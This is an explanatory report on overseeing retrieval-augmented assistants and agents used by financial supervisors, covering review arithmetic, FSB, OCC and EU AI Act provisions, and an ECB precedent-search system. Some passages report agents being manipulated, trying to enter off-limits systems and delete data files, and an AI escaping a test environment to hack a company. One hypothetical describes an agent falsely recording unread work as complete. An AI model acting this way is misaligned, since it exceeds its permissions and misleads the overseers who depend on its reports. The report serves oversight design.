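# Overseeing retrieval-augmented and agentic AI tools used in supervision: human review, explanations, uncertainty and continuous evaluation

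## Retrieval assistants, agents and four ways to oversee them

In supervision, public authorities such as bank supervisors and medicines regulators check whether firms are sound and follow the rules. Much of this work is reading statutes, circulars, inspection files, board minutes and the reports that firms must submit. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting likely next words. They can summarise a document or answer a question about it in seconds, but they can also produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones.

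Authorities have begun to use these models anyway, at first mostly for drafting and summarising. Two more ambitious forms are now arriving. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first finds passages in a document collection, and a language model then answers from them. An agent is a language-model system that plans and takes several steps with tools, such as searching, running code or sending messages. Official guidance calls for four safeguards around such tools: human review, explanations, communicated uncertainty, and evaluation that continues after release. How much each achieves is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on where the errors come from.

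### One question, from the document store to the citation

In a fictitious example, a supervisor at a central bank asks a retrieval assistant how soon a payment firm must report a serious outage. A circular from 2021 gives every firm 24 hours. An amendment from 2025 cuts that to four hours for large firms. So the right answer is four hours for large firms and 24 for the others.

The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (March 2026 version) describes software that splits documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, and stores the embeddings in a vector database, which can quickly find chunks similar to a query. The software then puts the best matches and the question into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. Some systems add a ranking step and citations; Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, found both in a chatbot that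 one financial authority was developing.

Errors can start before anyone asks a question, because someone has to load the documents and keep adding new ones. If the 2025 amendment sits in another department's folder, or exists only as a scan that the software cannot read, the assistant cannot find it. It will probably answer "24 hours" rather than report that it found nothing, because the old circular is there and closely matches the question.

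Chunks are often only a few paragraphs long, so splitting a document can separate a rule from its exception. If "within four hours" lands in one chunk and "this applies to large firms only" in the next, the first chunk alone appears to set a four-hour limit for all firms.

To search, the system converts the question into an embedding too and looks for chunks whose embeddings lie close to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors:

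$$\text{similarity}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|}$$

Here q is the embedding of the question and c is the embedding of the chunk. A value near 1 suggests that the two texts are about similar things, but the chunk may still not answer the question. A passage on outages at banks may well score higher than the right passage on payment firms. Dates are a worse problem, because two versions of a rule share nearly all their words. Their embeddings are therefore nearly the same, and similarity is little help in telling which version is in force. The system needs that information from another source, such as a repeal date recorded for each document.

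In the ranking step, a second, slower model reorders the candidates, and only the top few go into the prompt. If the prompt has room for five chunks and the amendment comes sixth, the assistant answers without it.

Then the language model writes its answer. It may combine two passages wrongly or add something that no passage contains, such as a rule that weekends do not count towards the deadline. A statement by a model that is false or has no support in the sources given for it is called a hallucination. Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the statements in an answer. It is easy to confuse with correctness, but the answer "24 hours for every firm" is fully grounded in the 2021 circular and still wrong. The last step is citation, which attaches a source to each statement. The link can lead to a real document that does not contain the claim.

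| Failure | Where it arises | What the supervisor sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Loading | "24 hours", with a genuine citation | A separate search, or a colleague who remembers the amendment |
| Wrong passage | Splitting, search or ranking | A rule for banks, or a rule without its exception | Opening the source and reading around the passage |
| Outdated rule | Loading, search or ranking | Repealed text that looks official | Checking whether the rule is still in force |
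| Unsupported sentence | Generation or citation | A remark about weekends, with a link beside it | Comparing the sentence with the linked passage |

When people speak of checking such an answer, most probably mean opening the linked source. This exposes a sentence that the source does not support, and often shows when the tool has used the wrong passage. If the tool has missed an amendment, opening the source can be worse than not checking, because the supervisor finds an official document that confirms the wrong answer.

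### From answering to acting

A plain retrieval assistant searches once and answers once, whereas an agent works in a cycle. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes a system that receives a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach. The tools may be databases, other models, or connections to other software.

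*AI Insights* gives the example of an agent writing a report on trends in renewable energy. The agent retrieves documents and fills a template with a first draft. Simple checks, which need no language model, confirm that the mandatory fields are filled in and that a date field holds a date. More elaborate checks then flag the section on government policy as thin and possibly out of date. The agent sends a narrower query about recent policy, merges the results into the draft, and repeats the process until the draft passes. The simple checks take little computing and are worth having, but they test only form, so they would accept the date of a repealed rule.

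The same guidance warns that the cycle can reinforce errors or continue without reaching the goal, and that repeated retrieval can compound bias or misinformation in the source data. It recommends firm stopping rules and a record that passes from step to step, so that a person can later reconstruct the order of events. Length alone also increases the risk of error. As a rough calculation, if each step is right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the probability that all ten steps in a chain are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real agents may do better than this, because a later step can correct an earlier one, or worse, because a later step can treat an earlier mistake as fact.

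Suppose the supervisor in the outage example has an agent instead of a chatbot and asks it to find every payment firm that missed the reporting deadline last year and write to each one. The agent retrieves the chunk that leaves out the exception, so it applies the four-hour limit to all firms. It searches the incident database, marks a small firm that reported after ten hours as late, and drafts a letter, which it also sends if it has access to email.

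The retrieval error is the same as in the chatbot, where a wrong sentence has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. That reader is a barrier, however weak. The agent passes the output of one step to the next without anyone reading it, so the firm may already have the letter by the time anyone at the authority looks at it. A letter or a leaked file is harder to recall than a draft is to delete. For oversight, what a tool can change outside its own draft therefore matters more than whether its maker calls it an agent. An agent that only reads and drafts is much closer to a chatbot in this respect, even if it takes fifty steps.

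*AI Insights* expects plain retrieval to remain in use alongside agents because it is simple, and because agents are slower, more expensive and harder to debug.

### Who uses these tools

The most detailed figures on how supervisors use generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) come from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. Prenio surveyed 42 authorities between January and March 2025. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI applications for supervision, but only 12 had one in use. The respondents belonged to a network in which authorities exchange experience with supervisory technology, so the sample probably over-represents authorities interested in such tools.

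Most of the applications in use did basic document work: drafting and editing inspection reports, summarising news or submissions, and translating. Staff often used public tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for this. Retrieval assistants that answer questions about an authority's own rules were mostly still experimental or in development. Only one authority had an application that supervisors needed to complete a supervisory process; elsewhere, using the tools was optional.

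Respondents most often named user acceptance and inaccurate information as difficulties, yet some also listed more accurate information among the benefits. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about hallucination while a tool only supplies supplementary information at the supervisor's discretion. This is a plausible account of their attitude, but optional use is a weak safeguard because supervisors who choose to use a tool may still read its output carelessly.

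Later surveys found more use, but they count different things. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 regulators, between October 2025 and January 2026 according to the trade outlet PYMNTS, and found that 52% were at least piloting generative AI and 28% were at least piloting agents. The *State of SupTech Report* of December 2025 covered 148 supervisors. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global in 2026, report that 36% of them said generative AI did not yet apply to their work, 30% were exploring it, 16% had pilots, 16% had limited deployment and 2% had sustained deployment with continuous improvement. In total, 34% were at the pilot stage or beyond, compared with 52% in the Cambridge survey.

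The gap is wider for agents. Fernández and colleagues describe only a handful of supervisors testing them, on low-risk and mostly internal tasks, and note that the Cambridge figure is higher. I don't expect the two to agree, because "agentic" can be read broadly and the Cambridge question covers a regulator's work in general, so an assistant that books meetings might count.

Two other sources report growing use of AI of all kinds. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, 25.7% of the 35 institutions covered in 2026 reported no use of AI. That leaves 74.3% with some use, up from 24.2% the year before, although in samples this small a change in who answers can move the share a lot. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) reports that 30% of authorities in emerging and developing economies were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited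 basis, up from 17% in 2024.

Because most use is still at the pilot stage, supervision has produced little operating experience to show whether the safeguards work. Much of the evidence has to come from law, medicine and programming, where the use of similar tools has been studied more closely.

### The safeguards and what each should prevent

Human review should stop a wrong output before it does harm. It takes two forms. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve an output or action before it takes effect, so the letter in the outage example waits until a supervisor approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so the letter goes out unless somebody stops it in time.

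The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses a slightly finer scale, which separates systems that recommend while a person decides from systems that act with a person's approval. It also asked 143 AI vendors for the highest level of autonomy their products allow. For 21% this was recommendation only, for 29% action with approval, for 26% action with a person able to intervene, and for 24% full autonomy. These products are for the financial industry in general, so the figures show what an authority could buy rather than what authorities have installed.

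A person in the loop can fail by accepting a wrong AI output (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance). Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, is one of several causes of overreliance, and the remedy depends on the cause. A supervisor who has the amendment on her desk and still follows the assistant's "24 hours" shows automation bias. A supervisor who has never heard of the amendment relies on the same wrong answer because he lacks the document, and telling him to be sceptical will not supply it.

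Explanations should give a reviewer grounds for accepting or rejecting an answer. For a retrieval assistant, the explanation is usually the source link or the quoted passage. For an agent, it may be a record of the steps it took and the results it received. Either can help only if it accurately reflects what produced the output and somebody reads it.

Right and wrong answers look alike, so a useful measure of uncertainty helps reviewers focus on the answers that need their attention. Confidence figures should be well calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A system can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person. Getting a trustworthy measure of uncertainty from a language model is a separate technical problem.

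Continuous evaluation means repeatedly measuring a system's quality after release, on real or representative use. It should prevent a tool from getting worse without anyone noticing, which can happen when rules change, staff ask new kinds of question, or the vendor replaces the underlying model. *AI Insights* says of agents that different models have different biases, so a change of model will probably require a new evaluation.

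These four methods partly depend on one another. Explanations and confidence figures have an effect only through a reviewer or a rule that withholds doubtful answers. Evaluation helps the authority decide whether to repair the tool, restrict it or switch it off, but it does not correct individual answers as they are produced.

### Errors left after review

About 70% of regulators put hallucinations and unreliable outputs among the top risks of AI, according to Garvey, Zhang and colleagues' (2026) summary of the Cambridge survey. But 63% also find it difficult to measure what AI contributes. A safeguard can still be judged by whether it leads to fewer wrong final decisions without adding too much time, which is separate from whether users trust the tool or like the explanations.

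The arithmetic needs three quantities. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of right answers that review spoils. A fraction 1−d of the errors survives, and a fraction f of the right answers turns wrong. The error rate after review is therefore

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and reviewers correct 6 of them, 4 errors remain. If the reviewers also change 2 of the 90 right answers to wrong ones, 6 answers are wrong after review. In the formula, e is 0.10, d is 0.60 and f is 2/90, or about 0.022, which gives 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

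Review helps only when ed is greater than (1−e)f, that is, when it corrects more answers than it spoils. People tend to forget the second term, and without it review looks as if it could only help. The condition gets harder to meet as the system gets better. If the same reviewers check 1,000 answers from a system with an error rate of 2%, 20 answers are wrong and the reviewers correct 12 of them. They also spoil about 22 of the 980 right ones, so roughly 30 answers end up wrong, compared with 20 without review. This assumes that d and f stay the same, which they may not. Reviewers might learn to leave a good system alone, or they might stop looking closely and miss more of the errors that remain.

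Here d counts only corrections, so a supervisor who doubts the 24-hour answer but replaces it with another wrong one does not add to d. Similarly, a supervisor who rejects a right answer, looks up the rule and arrives at the same answer loses time but does not add to f, so underreliance can be common while f stays low.

If each review takes five minutes, checking all 100 answers takes 500 minutes and leaves four fewer wrong answers, or about two hours per error avoided. That may be reasonable for a decision to withdraw a licence but far too long for an internal note. Suppose instead that a good uncertainty signal picks out 30 answers that contain 8 of the 10 errors, and that reviewers check only those, with the same skill as before. In 150 minutes, they correct 4.8 errors on average and spoil about 0.5 right answers. This leaves about 5.7 wrong answers, slightly fewer than after a full review.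 The gain depends entirely on the signal, because 30 answers picked at random would contain only about 3 of the errors.

The comparison also needs a baseline: the number of answers supervisors would get wrong without the tool. Six wrong answers in 100 is an improvement on ten, but if supervisors alone would have got only five wrong, the tool and its reviewers together have made supervision faster but less accurate. Planting errors and counting only how many the reviewers find measures something close to d, but it doesn't measure f or the baseline.

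For an agent, the timing of the correction also matters. A watcher who discovers the mistaken letter an hour after it went out has caught the error, but if we judge by the final decision, that catch counts towards d only if withdrawing the letter undoes the harm.

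## What regulators recommend

Most official texts on AI in finance concern firms rather than authorities building their own tools, such as the retrieval assistant in the outage example. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published a toolkit for authorities' own tools. The Financial Stability Board, the US Comptroller of the Currency and the Monetary Authority of Singapore have written about AI in banks and other financial companies. An authority can borrow from those texts, although they do not apply to it. The EU's AI Act is binding and covers public bodies as well as companies, but its main duties apply to a list of uses that does not include looking up a reporting deadline.

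### A toolkit for authorities

*AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (Bains, Conde and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, sets out a six-phase method for running an AI project inside an authority, from laying the foundations, through data and modelling, to evaluation and deployment. The authority should build a governance framework around this method that defines who is accountable for a model's results and how staff manage the model in operation. The paper offers no new policy positions and does not necessarily represent the IMF's views.

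Its rule on human review is that "humans should be kept in the loop for AI-augmented decision-making". This is hard to apply to a retrieval assistant because it is unclear what counts as the decision. If a supervisor asks for the deadline and then writes to the firm herself, a person has made the decision, which satisfies the rule even if she never opened the source. But if the decision includes trusting the assistant's reading of the circular, somebody has to check every answer, which adds hours of work a day.

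Bains and colleagues report that authorities find it difficult to build explainable and robust tools, especially with few skilled staff and old computer systems. They also warn that language models trained on diverse sources may not suit supervisory work without substantial adaptation.

Their evidence for AI in supervision is mostly about uptake. They cite a rise in authorities' use of generative AI from 8% to 19% between 2023 and 2024, but the number of respondents also grew from 64 to 164, so part of the rise may come from the change in who answered. They also report that the Bank of Thailand analyses the board minutes of the firms it supervises to assess compliance, and that the European Central Bank uses software to read questionnaires on the suitability of bank managers and flag possible problems. These examples show that authorities have found uses for AI, but not how often the software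 flags the wrong thing or how often staff notice.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices for firms

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies, but its decisions are not binding. It published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June 2026 and the final text on 15 October. Both contain 12 practices, four on governing the whole firm and eight on managing individual AI uses. The FSB called the draft a menu from which firms could choose according to their size and the risk of each use. The final practices are also voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

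The draft has a good general test for human review: people need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It then lists forms of oversight. A person may approve every decision, which the FSB thinks might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. A person may also step in periodically or only when necessary, for example when the system reports low confidence. The list also includes switches that stop or restrict a system, appeals for customers, and "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI tools raise alerts and people respond to them.

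The FSB calls the arrangement with occasional intervention "human-on-the-loop", but its definition is looser than the usual one because it doesn't require anyone to watch the system. If a person steps in only when the confidence score is low, wrong answers with high scores go unreviewed. The outage assistant's "24 hours" could well be such an answer.

The draft also recommends that firms track how often staff override the AI and investigate reviewers who repeatedly approve an agent's recommendations without changes. The approval rate is a weak signal by itself, though. If an agent is right 98 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves only two fewer recommendations than someone who approves all 100 without reading them. To tell the two apart, the firm must know which recommendations were wrong, so it has to recheck a sample or plant errors.

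The FSB distinguishes explaining how a system behaves overall from explaining how it reached a particular output. For an agent, explaining one output means tracing the reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions that led to it, and the draft recommends logs that people can follow live or read afterwards. Where a system is hard to explain, firms should add other controls, including more human oversight. But that oversight partly depends on the missing explanation, because a loan officer who cannot tell why a model rejected an applicant gains little from being told to review the decision more closely. Retrieval is easier to oversee because a supervisor can compare an answer with the source circular without knowing how the model works.

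The practice on monitoring is the most detailed of those related to the four safeguards. Under it, firms repeat their pre-release tests after release, try the system on new data, look for drift (a gradual change in the data or in the system's behaviour) and have staff try to break the system. The people who monitor the system should not be its designers. Where possible, firms should set thresholds for acceptable performance before they see any results. The FSB concedes that generative AI often has no single right answer, so testing may need subject experts. It describes the assessment of agents as an active area of research, because testers have to judge the actions along the way as well as the outcome. The practice contains no numerical threshold, so a firm could follow it whether it tolerates one wrong answer in ten or one in a thousand.

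The draft cites earlier publications by authorities and a set of case studies as evidence. In one case study, a large bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model, and postponed it. The case supports testing before release. Support for human review is thinner. Of the four footnotes in the chapter on human review, two give examples, one defines a term and one points to best practices that the US standards institute NIST is developing. None cites a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch. The examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, are closer to daily use because they come from supervisory work and from a programme in which firms test AI live. Even so, examples cannot establish how often such practices occur.

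### What changed between June and October

The FSB's final text is stricter about agents than the draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB attributes the change to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks of agents. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the final text ties the intensity of oversight to the materiality and risk of the use and to the autonomy, complexity and explainability of the AI.

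Most of this appeared in some form in the June draft, which named the same five factors and suggested defining which actions need approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope people had set for the agent. The draft listed this suggestion among many steps firms might take, but the October text makes it a separate recommendation.

A trigger's effect depends on where the firm or authority sets it. In the outage example, a trigger of "any message to a firm" would hold back the mistaken letter until a supervisor had read it. With "any letter that proposes a fine", the letter would go out without that check, because it says only that the firm reported late.

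The FSB also dropped its draft recommendation that, as agents became more common, firms should adapt their personnel controls to them and treat them as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees had some use, because an employee has an identity, limited access to systems and a manager, and the draft separately recommended individual identifiers and minimal access rights for agents. But personnel controls also rely on staff roughly understanding what a task is for. A new employee told to clear an authority's backlog of overdue incident reports knows that closing them all unread would not count, but an agent might do that and record the task as complete. An agent can also change in ways that an employee doesn't. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide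 AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that an agent's actions and capabilities can shift when it gains access to new tools or receives new prompts. A clean record may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will behave a few months later.

The final report includes a test of agents. DIGIT reports that testers at a large life insurer found that agents could be manipulated and could try to enter systems that were off limits, and that one tried to delete data files. This is direct evidence that the risk exists, but it does not show whether a person at an approval screen would have recognised and refused those attempts.

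### The Comptroller's framework and Singapore's guidelines

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. It mainly covers generative AI and agents, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", following the Trump administration's usage. The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements for banks, according to National Law Review. Banks still have an obvious reason to prepare for what examiners will look at. Examiners consider six topics (purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance), which the OCC divides into sixteen components.

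The amount of human involvement should depend on the consequences of an action, the system's autonomy and whether anyone can reverse it. Reversibility, which is not among the FSB's five factors, is arguably the most useful of all these criteria because staff can judge it without understanding the model. The OCC notes, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

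The OCC also says that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system does, and that clicking a button does not necessarily amount to oversight. Of the four, capacity is the easiest to check. For example, a reviewer with 400 approvals in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, with no breaks.

The framework warns that a system can work well technically while doing harm. For example, an agent that sends incorrect letters can still have good uptime and response times. Banks should therefore consider limiting an agent's permissions, capping how many actions it can take in a given time, and having ways to suspend it. A cap of ten letters an hour would give someone time to notice errors, though it would not prevent them. The OCC also considers that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that can answer the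 same prompt differently or that depend on an outside vendor's model. It encourages banks to consider whether their vendors must announce material changes in advance. National Law Review's account of these recommendations lists considerations for examiners but gives no results on how well the controls work.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how strong the controls should be, including human oversight, explainability, testing, monitoring and change management. Rating reliance separately makes sense because the same chatbot is riskier in a team that no longer reads the circulars itself. The guidelines state principles and leave firms to decide details,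 such as what counts as adequate human oversight of a particular tool.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machines. The others are systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, recruiting staff, deciding on public benefits, and several tasks in policing and the courts. An amending law has delayed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products to August 2028.

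A tool that answers bank supervisors' questions about their own rules is not on the list. Some tools closer to enforcement also fall outside it. One of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, excludes systems meant for tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the policing category. Even a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile individuals. So the four articles below probably won't apply to most retrieval assistants used in supervision. An authority could still adopt them as its own standard, and its staff will also encounter them when examining a bank's credit-scoring system.

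Article 13 requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, to design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and the known circumstances that can affect accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can provide to help explain its output.

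Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, but only requires that the system enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. An on-screen warning might satisfy this requirement even if it doesn't help overseers catch more errors. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. There, as a rule, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

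Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to follow its instructions for use, monitor its operation, suspend it if it presents a risk, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

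Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate the system continuously, by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime according to a written plan. This requirement has a weak point, because the provider often cannot see how staff elsewhere use the system and depends on them for data. An authority that builds a high-risk tool for itself would have the duties of both provider and user.

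### How to show a user that an answer is doubtful

| | Financial Stability Board | Comptroller of the Currency | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary for firms | Guide for bank examiners | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Human review | Varies with risk; triggers for approving agents' actions | Varies with consequences, autonomy and reversibility | Overseers can disregard, reverse and stop |
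| Explanation | Overall behaviour and single outputs; logs for agents | Reviewers have the information to judge an output | Instructions that make output interpretable |
| Uncertainty | Spread of outputs in tests; confidence scores as an example | Verification of statements in higher-impact situations | Accuracy figures in the instructions |
| Monitoring | Repeated tests, checks for drift, attempts to break the system | Tests that allow for changing behaviour | Data collection over the system's lifetime |

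Communicating uncertainty gets the least attention of the four safeguards. The FSB's draft covers it as a dimension of testing called "range of output", the spread of results a system produces. The FSB generally prefers a narrow range. That may be sensible for a forecast, but a language model can be consistent and wrong. For example, if the amendment is missing from its documents, the outage assistant could answer "24 hours" twenty times out of twenty, which is a very narrow range around a wrong answer.

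The draft also mentions confidence scores twice, first as a signal to involve a person and then, in a footnote on automation bias, as something a system might provide. The footnote does not specify whether users should see a number, a word or a colour, or whether anyone should check the score against actual accuracy. A system that is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence would fit the description.

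The accuracy figure that Article 13 requires is an average, so a supervisor may know that 92 answers in 100 are right without knowing whether the one in front of her is. Article 14 is more relevant because it requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, but a provider could try to achieve this without displaying any measure of confidence. Under the Comptroller's controls, banks limit what a system may send customers automatically and verify its statements to them when more is at stake. None of these provisions specifies how a developer should show users that a particular answer is doubtful.

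### Approvals and the volume of actions

The texts agree that oversight should increase with risk. They agree much less on how many of an agent's actions a person should approve and how much of the monitoring can be left to software.

The argument for requiring many approvals is strongest where the harm is irreversible. Reading a letter before it goes out takes a minute or two, while correcting one that wrongly accuses a firm can take weeks. A public authority must also be able to name the official who made the decision. Recent incidents have added pressure for approvals, including one in July 2026, mentioned by CNA, in which OpenAI's technology escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. However, that incident gives weak support for approvals, because an approval step can stop only the actions that pass through it, and an escaped agent's actions may not.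 Tight limits on access are more relevant to that risk.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* makes the opposing argument, presenting the FSB's June draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. The draft partly supports this reading. The FSB wrote that monitoring of agents may in some cases need to be continuous or performed by AI, and that AI-in-the-loop may become warranted as firms run more AI uses. But the same chapter recommends approval checkpoints and leaves people accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring, so the headline goes considerably further than the draft.

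An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose an authority's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful. At one minute each, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. If the reviewers catch 60% of the harmful actions, 40 still get through.

Now suppose an automated monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. It raises 585 alerts, 90 of them real. People can review these in under ten hours, and if they again catch 60%, they stop 54 harmful actions and 46 get through. The authority stops six fewer harmful actions than it would without the monitor, but saves about 157 hours. It might still catch those six, since reviewers may be more attentive when about one case in seven is real than when one in a hundred is.

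The monitor's 90% is the weak point, because a monitor that draws on the same documents as the agent will tend to make the same mistakes. In the outage example, it would compare the letter with the passage that lacks the exception and rate the accusation as well supported, whereas a supervisor who knows the rule would object at once. In its advice on testing, the FSB's draft makes the related point that comparing two systems helps most when they use different data or methods.

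The 90% is also hard to measure. The 9,415 actions the monitor does not flag include only ten harmful ones, so a random sample of 200 would contain 0.2 of them on average. The authority could check a sample that size every day for a week and quite possibly find none. It would learn faster by planting known errors, but only about the kinds of error it planted.

An authority can use more than one method to oversee the 10,000 actions. If 200 of them are letters to firms and the rest are searches and drafts, a person can read every letter at the same pace in less than three and a half hours and leave the rest to the monitor. The OCC's criterion of reversibility leads to roughly this division. It works only if the authority has correctly identified the irreversible actions, and it could easily overlook a search that sends a confidential file name to an outside service.

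## Search and document-review tools built for supervisors

Official guidance calls for testing but contains few test results. *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (Aarab, 2025) provides some results for a search system meant for the teams that supervise the euro area's largest banks. There is less evidence for the other three cases: a research project that is still running, a proposal to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and Elsa, an assistant that staff at the US Food and Drug Administration already use.

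### Matching new findings to old ones

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, but the European Central Bank (ECB) must approve the models and any material changes. Inspectors investigate the model and write a report, in which each finding describes a breach of a law or of a non-binding standard. The team supervising the bank then attaches measures to the findings, such as an obligation to repair the model or a limitation that keeps capital adequate in the meantime. No strict rules connect findings to measures, so the teams rely on judgement and precedent. Banks with the same defect should get similar treatment, but a supervisor can hardly remember every earlier case.

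Aarab, who works at the ECB but writes in his own name, built a system that lets a supervisor enter a new finding and receive a ranked list of similar past findings, along with the measures that followed. The database holds about 7,000 findings from investigations since 2017.

The search starts with a filter. Each finding carries a list of the articles it concerns in the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main law on bank capital. If A and B are the articles of two findings, their overlap is the number of shared articles divided by the number of different articles in the two lists together:

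$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The system keeps a past finding only if its articles overlap with the new finding's by at least one third and pass a similar test of whether they belong to the same branches of the regulation. Suppose a new finding concerns Articles 181 and 182, and an old one concerns 181, 185 and 189. They share one article out of four, so the overlap, J, is 0.25. The system discards the old finding, even if both describe the same defect, and no later step can restore it.

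Next comes a keyword score based on BM25, a standard formula in search engines. In its basic form, the score of a past finding f for a new finding q is

$$\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{n_t\,(k+1)}{n_t + k\,(1-b+b\,L/\bar{L})}$$

Here n_t is the number of times the term t occurs in f, L is the length of f, and L̄ is the average length. IDF is larger for rare terms, so "conversion factor" counts for more than "bank". The constants k and b are 1.6 and 0.75. In a finding of average length, a term that occurs ten times counts only about 2.2 times as much as a term that occurs once, which stops one repeated word from dominating the result. Aarab uses a variant that penalizes long documents less and treats each reference to an article as a single term.

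The system also compares embeddings by cosine similarity. To adapt the embedding model to supervisory language, Aarab deleted half the words of each text at random and trained the model to reconstruct the original, first on the regulation and then on the findings. This training needs no expert labels. The final score is the average of the keyword and embedding similarities.

The system generates no text, although the paper's title includes "LLM". It uses a small six-layer embedding model to return a list of real documents, so it cannot invent a precedent. It can miss one, however, and the supervisor cannot tell from the results whether a precedent was missed or never existed. The supervisor still has to decide whether a retrieved case is truly similar, whether the law has changed since, and which measure to impose. Aarab names changes in regulation as a limitation because they make comparable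 cases harder to find.

### How well the search worked

Aarab used two measures of ranking quality. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant result, so a search whose first relevant finding is in second place scores 0.5. Average precision takes all relevant results into account. If the relevant findings are in places 1, 3 and 6, the shares of results that are relevant up to those places are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is the mean of these, 0.72. Averaging each measure over many searches gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and the mean average precision (MAP).

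Both measures require someone to know which findings are relevant, but nobody had compared each test finding with all 7,000 others, and the experts had identified only some of the relevant ones. A good system would therefore lose points for finding relevant ones the experts had missed. To limit this problem, Aarab mixed the known relevant findings with a random sample of the rest, ran the search on this small collection, and averaged the scores over many samples. A random sample probably contains few relevant findings that the experts overlooked. Even so, a perfect system would score only about 0.94 in his simulation.

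| Method | MAP | MAP with article filter | MRR with article filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Embeddings, not adapted | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Best keyword method | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Embeddings, adapted | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Keywords and adapted embeddings | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Perfect system (simulated) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The combined system scores best, but the small collections make the task much easier than real use. In the simulation, each collection had 100 randomly drawn findings and three known relevant ones. The real test probably used about the same number, because random ordering scored about 0.07, which is the expected score for three relevant findings among 103. Among all 7,000 findings, random ordering would score about 0.002.

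The results may also overstate the benefit of the article filter. With the filter on, even random order scores 0.57, roughly what one would expect if the filter left only about four of the 100 irrelevant findings. The same share of the full database would be nearly 300 findings, which the system would still have to rank. The test is also somewhat circular, because Aarab defines similar findings as those about the same breach of the regulation, and the filter selects findings by article of the regulation.

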